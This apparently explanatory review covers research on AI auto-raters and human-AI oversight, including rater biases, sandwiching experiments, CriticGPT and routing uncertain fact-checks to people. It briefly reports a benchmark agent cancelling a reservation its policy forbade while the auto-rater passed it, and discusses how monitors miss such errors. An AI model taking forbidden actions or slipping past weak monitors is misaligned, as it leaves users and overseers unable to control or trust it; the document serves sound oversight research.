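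Developers can also train the auto-rater to be less biased. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an approach by Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) that rewards an auto-rater for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict whichever answer comes first. This should reduce position bias. But an auto-rater that prefers a confident but made-up answer in both orders would still earn the reward for consistency.

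### What stronger auto-raters still miss

Stronger models have smaller biases. Yang and colleagues compared eight auto-raters on LLMBar and found that the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers changed (a correlation of −0.96). Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. But newer versions aren't always better. No MiniMax release showed a reliable gain in accuracy over the one before it.

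Some auto-rater errors change direction instead of shrinking. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change a database, subject to a written policy. In one episode, a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled the reservation anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the auto-rater passed the episode.

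Two annotators labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and 55 that were correct in every respect. Im tested three OpenAI models as auto-raters, with and without the policy document. For comparison, Im also tested a simple rule, with no model, that checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened. The last column shows how often each rater agreed with the annotators on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes in the study.

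| Rater | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement on the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6 |

The two older models passed nearly everything, with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, was about as likely to be too lenient as too strict when it didn't have the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

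The policy made Sol stricter without making it better at telling good episodes from bad ones. In 53 episodes, the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Without the policy, Sol marked 64% of these and 20% of the fully correct episodes as failures, a gap of 44 points. With the policy, it marked 96% and 73% as failures, a gap of 23 points.

Sol may have been stricter partly because it failed episodes for missteps that the agent later corrected, whereas the annotators accepted an episode as compliant if it ended in a permitted state. The two annotators, one of whom was Im, came from the same organisation and often disagreed about compliance (a kappa of 0.31). The simple rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was due. Still, a developer who switched from GPT-4.1 to Sol and added the policy would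 see the pass rate fall sharply even though the agents had not changed.

In other cases, strong auto-raters miss an effect altogether. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task. Some teams had an AI assistant while collecting ideas, and others had it only afterwards, while selecting and developing them. Four experts rated the early-access teams' proposals 0.59 standard deviations higher than the late-access teams'. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the same proposals with the same rubric, and their scores showed practically no difference between the two groups (−0.08).

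The models did quite well by the usual checks. Their scores correlated with the experts' at 0.61, they were consistent with one another, and they also found that teams with the assistant did better than teams without it. But they were more lenient about quantity. Late-access teams submitted more proposals, and for each extra proposal the experts' scores fell by 0.18 points and the models' by only 0.06. This explains only a small part of the disagreement. The assistant was a DeepSeek model, but auto-raters favoring their own model family doesn't explain the disagreement, because the result stayed the same without the two DeepSeek auto-raters. Most of the disagreement arose because the experts found the late-access proposals less original and less suited to the task, and the models didn't.

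Creativity has no objectively correct score, so the experts could be wrong. They agreed with one another only modestly, and the timing effect is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. The evidence for the gap between experts and models is stronger, at 0.66 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.22. A company that relied on the models would conclude that timing doesn't matter, and ten consistent sets of scores would make that conclusion seem reliable.

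### What the remedies leave in place

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends judging each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. This deals with position bias but takes twice as many judgments and may leave many ties. On SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have left hundreds of pairs undecided. Telling the model to ignore the order takes only one judgment per pair but is less reliable. All nine of Kohli's auto-raters still favoured the first answer after such an instruction. Swapping doesn't reduce length bias or self-preference, because the order doesn't change how long an answer is or how familiar it is to the model.

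*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests countering length bias by telling the auto-rater to penalise unnecessary length, or by cutting all answers to the same length. Cutting could remove the part that makes an answer right or wrong.

Grading against a reference can help. In Im's study, tau2-bench's own scoring compared the final database with an answer key and matched the annotators on 82% of episodes, more than any auto-rater did. But a company can rarely write an answer key for live conversations, and Sol's results suggest that a set of rules is a poor substitute. A reference can also make an auto-rater too strict with correct answers that differ from it. GPT-4o graded the fire-safety answers against official replies, which may be why it rejected so many that people accepted.

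An auto-rater given a rubric may still fail to recognise the qualities the rubric describes, as the creativity experiment with ten models showed. Self-preference also persists when auto-raters use rubrics.

Mixed panels reduce the effect of any one model's biases, including its preference for its own answers. Kohli points out that in an earlier study by Verga and colleagues (2024), panels beat the average auto-rater, but not necessarily the best one. A team without golden labels can't tell which auto-rater is best, so a panel is a reasonable choice. But voting can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, and none of the consistently effective methods recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the golden labels.

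## What would count as people with AI assistance beating the auto-rater?

People might catch some of the mistakes that auto-raters share. To test this, researchers can compare AI-assisted people against unaided people, the auto-rater, or whichever of those two is more accurate. Only the last comparison can establish complementarity, meaning that people and AI together judge more accurately than either alone.

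### Choosing the comparison

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's prediction, which was still worse than the AI alone, at 73%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares this result with another from the same experiment, in which people classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's prediction.

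The bird result is complementarity, because 90% is higher than both 73% and 81%. Beating the AI would not have been enough. If people had scored 78% with the AI's help, they would have beaten it by five points and still done better to ignore it. The condition is therefore:

accuracy of the combination > max(accuracy of the human, accuracy of the AI)

Vaccaro and colleagues call this "human–AI synergy", and they call an improvement on unaided people "human augmentation". Augmentation matters where the law or safety rules require a person to decide. But a team that is free to use the auto-rater alone gains nothing from assisted raters who do worse than it, even if they do better than unaided raters.

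### Raters who copy the AI

A rater who always copies the AI's verdict is exactly as accurate as the AI. This simple deference would have raised people's accuracy in the hotel-review task from 55% to 73% without any of them reading a review. So an improvement over unaided people doesn't show that anyone checked the AI's work.

A slightly cleverer strategy is to answer the items you know and copy the AI on the rest. Suppose an auto-rater is right on 800 of 1,000 items. A rater feels sure about 300 of them and gets 290 right, while the auto-rater gets 260 of those right. She copies it on the other 700, where it is right 540 times. Her total of 830 beats the auto-rater, and if she would have scored below 830 alone, the result also counts as complementarity. But she never judged whether any of the auto-rater's arguments were sound. If a stronger auto-rater gets 296 of her 300 items right, the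 same strategy will leave her six items behind it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, think this strategy may partly explain an earlier success. In Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the model alone or unaided people. Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on exam-style factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and did best when they sent none. This fits with people mostly answering from what they already knew. But people also talk longer about hard questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that the conversations were useless. It also didn't appear on questions about long stories, where participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the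 whole story.

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 participants and an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. They chose two-option questions on which unaided people would do little better than chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, which is well above chance but significantly worse than the model alone. Another group also read the model's arguments for both options and was right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the model's score.

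### The most that routing can gain

Whether a combination can beat both parties depends on how their mistakes overlap. Take an invented set of 1,000 items on which an auto-rater and a human have each given a verdict:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 620 | 80 |
| Human wrong | 180 | 120 |

The AI is right on 800 items (80%) and the human on 700 (70%). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of disagreement. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong, here 0.08. The risk, R, is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI right, here 0.18.

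Now imagine a perfect router, which picks the right verdict whenever either party has it. It fails only on the 120 items that both got wrong, so it scores 88%. That equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity (80 + 8) and also the human's accuracy plus the risk (70 + 18). Its gain over the AI is therefore Ω and its gain over the human is R. The gain over the better of the two is the smaller number:

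gain of a perfect router = min(Ω, R)

The two accuracies alone don't determine this gain. If the human were right only on items that the AI also got right, Ω would be 0 and even a perfect router would stay at 80%. If the two never made a mistake on the same item, a perfect router would score 100%. Shi and colleagues express the overlap as a covariance, which is the share of items both get wrong minus the share one would expect if their errors were independent. In the example, this is 0.12 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.06. The opportunity is what independent errors would give, less the covariance:

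Ω = 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.08

A high ceiling doesn't prove that people know something the AI doesn't. If the items are yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would be right on about 100 of the AI's 200 mistakes, so a perfect router choosing between the AI and the coin would score about 90%, higher than its score with the human. Some of any measured opportunity comes from this kind of luck, perhaps including some of the roughly 13% that Shi and colleagues found across eight datasets. The ceiling is most useful for ruling out improvement, because when Ω is close to zero, no way of choosing between the two verdicts will help.

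The ceiling also applies only to verdicts that already exist. An assisted rater can exceed it if, for example, the assistant finds a web page that lets her solve an item that she and the AI would both have got wrong. Assistance can also lower the ceiling. In the example, the human is right on 40% of the items the AI gets wrong and 77.5% of the items it gets right. If assistance changes these figures to 20% and 92.5%, the human's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but the opportunity falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and a perfect router can reach only 84%. Shi and colleagues therefore report human accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong.

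### What a real router gains

A real router doesn't know which verdict is right, so it sometimes replaces a correct AI verdict with a wrong human one. Its result is simple bookkeeping:

accuracy of the hybrid = accuracy of the AI + AI errors corrected − right AI verdicts overridden

Suppose the router sends people the 250 items on which the auto-rater is least confident. If only the human is right on 50 of these and only the auto-rater on 40, the hybrid gains 10 items and scores 81%. On the other 160, both are right or both are wrong, so the human verdicts cost money without changing the accuracy. If the router picked 250 items at random instead, people would correct about 20 of the auto-rater's errors but override about 45 of its right verdicts, and accuracy would fall to 77.5%. The router has to find items where the human is more likely to be right than the auto-rater, which can exist even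 when people are less accurate overall.

The same calculation applies to an assisted rater who decides every item. If the auto-rater is right 80% of the time and she corrects half its mistakes, she gains 100 items in 1,000. She does worse than the auto-rater only if she also overturns more than 100 of its 800 correct verdicts. If the auto-rater is right 95% of the time, correcting half its mistakes gains only 25 items, so she must leave more than 97% of its correct verdicts alone to beat it.

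### What the experiments found on average

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, which puts different tasks on one scale. Compared with people alone, the combinations did clearly better (g = 0.64). Compared with the better party, they did worse:

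| Combination against the better party alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A weak rater who follows a strong AI's advice only some of the time will usually do worse than the AI alone, while a strong rater can ignore most of the advice and still pick up a few useful corrections.

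These results seem discouraging for rating AI outputs, because grading is a decision task and the auto-rater is often the stronger party. But the AI in these experiments was mostly not generative. It typically supplied a predicted label for something like a picture or a review, whereas a modern assistant can look up sources or point to a particular error. The results also vary enormously, and sampling error accounts for only 2% of the variation, so the average poorly predicts the result of any one design. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall effect in either direction. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about dividing the work.

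The participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. But trained raters often learn how they scored on items with golden labels, so single-session experiments may well underestimate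 them.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20, so there is no good reason to think it has grown since 2023. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but this comparison was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

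Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone. The other 88% could show that AI helps people, but not that people add anything to the AI. The analysis also relied on auto-raters. A GPT model extracted the numbers, and a Claude model checked a sample and found no errors in the figures from 30 papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies reached the same conclusion, so old technology alone is unlikely to explain it.

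### What makes a comparison unfair

Even an experiment with the right comparison can give the wrong answer if one side has an advantage, such as more votes per question, which is easy to overlook. For the independent raters in the earlier example, who are each right 80% of the time, going from three votes to seven would raise the majority's accuracy from about 90% to about 97%. On a set of fact-finding questions, Shi and colleagues at first had 7.26 unassisted answers per question but only about 3.15 assisted ones, because they had accidentally included answers from an earlier collection in the unassisted group. These extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed them.

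They found a similar problem in a quiz on cultural knowledge, where raters marked four statements true or false. Their program accepted only one answer format and silently dropped 25.8% of the unassisted ratings. It dropped only 0.08% in one assisted condition, where the interface controlled the format. This difference in dropped ratings accounted for most of that condition's apparent advantage.

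Search access also matters, because if only the auto-rater or only the people can search the web, the experiment partly measures the value of a search engine. Shi and colleagues' comparison has this weakness on two datasets, where the auto-raters could search but the assistants that helped the human raters could not. Most of the instructions also didn't specify whether the human raters could search the web themselves, so nobody knows how many did.

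The groups of raters should also be comparable, ideally through random assignment. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in a separate study and can't show that the assignment was random. On one dataset, 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings, while 43 took part in one of the assisted conditions. A few unusually careful or careless raters could noticeably affect the results of a group of 11.

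Routing adds another risk, because a team can try many rules and report the best one. Suppose twenty rules have no real effect, and chance moves each one's score by about a percentage point in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best rule will typically look almost two points better than the auto-rater. Shi and colleagues set their confidence thresholds on separate training items, but picked the best routing policy for each setup by its score on the test items. That favours routing, so their finding that routing brought no gain on average is more convincing.

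Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use a cleaner procedure. They choose the review rule on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on separate cases. Their rule sets when a person should review an AI agent's answer to a question about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%. Two auto-raters that are equally accurate alone can likewise differ in how much human help they need, so a team has to test each combination of auto-rater and human review it might use.

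## Did the first experiments with assisted raters beat the model alone?

The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, people who could question a language model scored about 10 percentage points higher on difficult questions than the model did alone. In a 2024 experiment on computer code, people with an AI assistant wrote reviews about as thorough as the assistant's and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. In a more recent experiment, people spent about 20 minutes researching each of a model's answers and did no better than if they had copied them.

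Most of this research is about amplified oversight (also called scalable oversight), which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems they could not judge well on their own.

### Sandwiching

Amplified oversight is hard to test on the tasks it is meant for, because nobody can judge the outputs well enough to write the golden labels that would show whether the assistance worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get expert-quality results out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end.

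Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The researchers ask whether people without medical training could get only sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. The participants might, for example, accept only advice that the model repeats consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then judge how well this worked.

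If such a method succeeds, it might also work where no expert is available. This isn't guaranteed, because the mistakes of a model slightly ahead of its users may be much easier to spot than those of a model far ahead of everyone.

### Critiques of summaries

Before anyone had tried sandwiching, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simpler kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

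The raters had to list everything wrong with a summary of one aspect of a long text, reading only as much of the text as they needed. In the assisted condition, they saw eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some of the summaries came from the same model, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately inserted a subtle flaw.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more problems and gave the model's summaries lower marks, an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. A rater who sees eight complaints may accept some bad ones, so the hidden flaws were an important check. Assisted raters found them 45% of the time, and unassisted raters 27%. The people who wrote the summaries with hidden flaws also judged whether each listed problem was valid. The valid share was 71% with assistance and 73% without it, so assisted raters were not just accepting more complaints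 of any quality.

Saunders and colleagues compared assisted raters with unassisted ones, not with the model alone. The assisted raters took most of the problems they listed from the model, and edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Perhaps the model's eight critiques would have covered the hidden flaws just as often on their own, though probably with more invalid complaints.

In these experiments, the models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to write a critique that explained the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A rater who sees only the critiques may therefore miss flaws for which the same model, used as an auto-rater, would have lowered the answer's score.

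### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified sandwiching experiment later that year. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, not enough to read the story, but they could search its text.

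Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The accuracies were, in percent:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
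| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The third row gives the baseline, for which the model reasoned about each question 20 times and a second model chose the best attempt. Individuals with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than this on both tasks. They also did far better than unassisted people, so the result meets the condition for complementarity. With only 100 questions, chance could easily move a score by three or four points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

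According to their notes, participants working on MMLU learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, and some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose contradictions. On QuALITY, they reported asking for a quotation that supported the answer and then looking for it in the story.

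The table leaves out one of the five people on each task because sandwiching requires people who are worse at the task than the model. Without help, one of the two scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. But a company hiring raters would want these two, since they did better alone than the other participants did on average with the assistant.

Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after each question, which raters don't usually get to see. This feedback probably made little difference, since accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. When the four people's vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew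 too little about the subject to doubt them.

### Real bugs and invented ones

Two years later, OpenAI tested assistance on work that its contractors were already doing for ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in short Python programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each bug, and used these as golden labels.

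Other contractors reviewed the programs without assistance. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They add that some people could surely beat the models, but that these contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's outputs.

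A review that lists more problems will usually catch more real bugs, but it will also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. Contractors therefore judged separately whether a review missed anything serious and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. CriticGPT's reviews had many more of these than people's reviews did.

In the human-critic teams, the contractor started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors either kept or deleted most comments and seldom added their own. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, the teams' reviews were much more thorough than those of unassisted people. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms. Making CriticGPT write shorter reviews also reduced its false alarms, but then it missed more bugs. The teams achieved a better balance between false alarms and missed bugs than CriticGPT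 did at any review length.

The contractors improved on the critic, mainly by removing bad comments, but this didn't make the reviews more popular. In blind comparisons with an unassisted person's review, contractors preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time and a team's 60% of the time. The evidence on false alarms is also weaker than the evidence on bugs caught, because contractors agreed with one another much less on whether a review contained nitpicks than on whether it mentioned a known bug.

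McAleese and colleagues then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of it not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. But the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and there were no golden labels to show how many of the lower ratings were deserved.

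An experiment in the appendix came closest to testing a rater's usual job. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. But a developer who grades a model's best answers to hard problems could easily face the same disadvantage.

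### Were people checking the model or filling its gaps?

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people in the MMLU experiment mostly answered what they already knew and copied the assistant on the rest, which helps only while people know things the model doesn't. Their reanalysis of the transcripts linked longer conversations to wrong answers. It also found that people who restarted the conversation at least once did worse, although participants had recommended restarting as a way to catch contradictions. Both patterns appeared again when Bowman's team ran the experiment with a stronger model. But people may have restarted more often when a question was hard, which could explain why they did worse.

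This explanation doesn't fit QuALITY, where people hadn't had time to read the story. They could still find the assistant's quotation in the text and check whether it supported the answer. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can correct a model, at least when they have the source in front of them and can search it quickly.

In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, people had little knowledge of their own and no text to search. Each participant answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language). The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, so the model alone scored 75%. The two groups who could question the model scored 69% and 73%, while unassisted accuracy was only 55%.

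The extended version of the study shows how the participants ended up less accurate than the model. Across all 768 answers, they were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions it had got right. Twenty of the 72 successes weren't really corrections, because the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose false statements are consistent with each other.

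### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had completed a small trial version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject as before, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer with reasoning by a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

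Half of the freelancers also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so they could have done as well by copying every GPT-4 answer. Each was paid at least $840 for up to 16 hours of research.

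The freelancers' research usually made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many freelancers wrote that they had become surer the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. In the second wave of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

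A search that finds no error is good evidence that an answer is right when it would probably have exposed a wrong one. These searches were poor tests, because for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The freelancers could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their confidence rose less for the wrong ones.

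Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the freelancers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. One possible explanation is that GPT-4's answers pulled most of the freelancers towards its own score, which helped the weak researchers and held back the strong ones. If so, the answers also weakened the independent judgement the freelancers needed to correct GPT-4. But ten people are too few to be sure, and they were recruited separately from the randomised groups.

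Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about amplified oversight in general. They didn't test longer debates between models, every question had two options, and the research questions were often unhelpful. Some freelancers may have been poorly motivated. In the first wave, which had no bonus for accuracy, those who received the research questions did significantly worse than those who didn't, but this difference disappeared in the second wave.

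The study was large enough to suggest that these particular research questions probably didn't help much. The published averages and their spread suggest a gain of at most about one percentage point. The study is much weaker evidence about raters who know the subject or have easier claims to check, and Recchia and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may be weaker in both cases.

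## Can people and an auto-rater together beat the auto-rater at fact-checking?

Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each answer, although three quarters of the answers were already right. A team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used human raters more selectively, letting an auto-rater decide the cases where it was confident and asking people only about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report that this routing raised accuracy on a fact-checking task from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw web evidence that the auto-rater had found.

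People therefore added something to the auto-rater, even though it was better at fact-checking than they were. But the raters behind the 91.3% figure had also had more practice, and a later experiment suggests that the evidence contributed little.

### The sentences and the people who checked them

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team chose fact-checking because chatbots make false statements, people find these hard to check, and the truth of a sentence is arguably more objective than its helpfulness. The set-up is a form of sandwiching, because the crowd raters are worse at checking facts than the auto-rater, which is worse than experts.

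The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example the researchers made up, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters also see the rest of the answer, which explains that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

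Three people trained in fact-checking rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the golden label. The team discarded every sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking.

The raters came from Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. The team selected them for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. They could search the web and were instructed to put quality before quantity. An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, which slightly favours the auto-rater because it always gave a verdict.

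In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences without AI help for an hour or two each. Jain and colleagues used only the first 28 ratings from each person, so that fast raters wouldn't dominate the results. This left an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

### How the auto-rater checks a sentence

The auto-rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained further on fact-checks written by people. It checked a sentence in five steps, which the paper illustrates with the example of strawberries being a good source of vitamin C.

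The auto-rater first splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. It searches the web, getting about five results per query, until it has enough information to judge both claims. It selects the most useful quotations from the results. One gives the daily requirement for adults as 40 mg of vitamin C, and another gives the vitamin C content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. It then explains what the quotations imply for each claim and rates the claim. Finally, it rates the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is accurate.

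The team ran this procedure 50 times per sentence. A program discarded replies in the wrong format, including any with a quotation that didn't match the search results word for word, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority vote among the remaining replies was the auto-rater's verdict, and the share of replies that gave that verdict was the AI confidence. This could not fall below 0.5 because the model used only two verdicts.

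### Sending people the uncertain sentences

The auto-rater alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human ratings and 80.6% for the human majority vote. An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote without explaining the difference, but that is still lower than the auto-rater's accuracy.

The auto-rater's confidence was fairly well calibrated, though, so its mistakes tended to be where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set.

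On those 280 sentences, the auto-rater was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. That is about 169 correct verdicts against 200, so using the human verdicts gains about 30. As a share of the whole set:

gain = share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)

gain = 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016

The reported score for people and the auto-rater together is 89.3%, 1.6 percentage points above the auto-rater's 87.7%. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.012). People alone did worse than the auto-rater, so the combination beat both, which is called complementarity.

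People were also less accurate on the uncertain sentences, but their accuracy fell much less than the auto-rater's. The majority vote dropped from 80.6% on the whole set to 71.3% on these sentences, while the auto-rater dropped from 87.7% to 60.5%. If the same sentences had been equally hard for both, the auto-rater would have kept its lead and routing would not have improved accuracy.

The same reasoning determines the threshold. When a well-calibrated auto-rater has a confidence of 0.55, it is right about 55% of the time, so the sentence should go to people if they are right 70% of the time on such sentences. At a confidence of 0.95, people would have to be right more than 95% of the time. Raising the threshold helps until people are no more accurate than the auto-rater on the next sentences they would receive. In the first wave, routing beat the auto-rater at a range of thresholds below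 0.74, and 0.62 was among the best.

Human verdicts from a later wave were better, with 84.5% of the 280 sentences judged correctly. Using these verdicts, the formula gives a gain of about 3.5 points. The paper reports a total of 91.3%, which matches after rounding.

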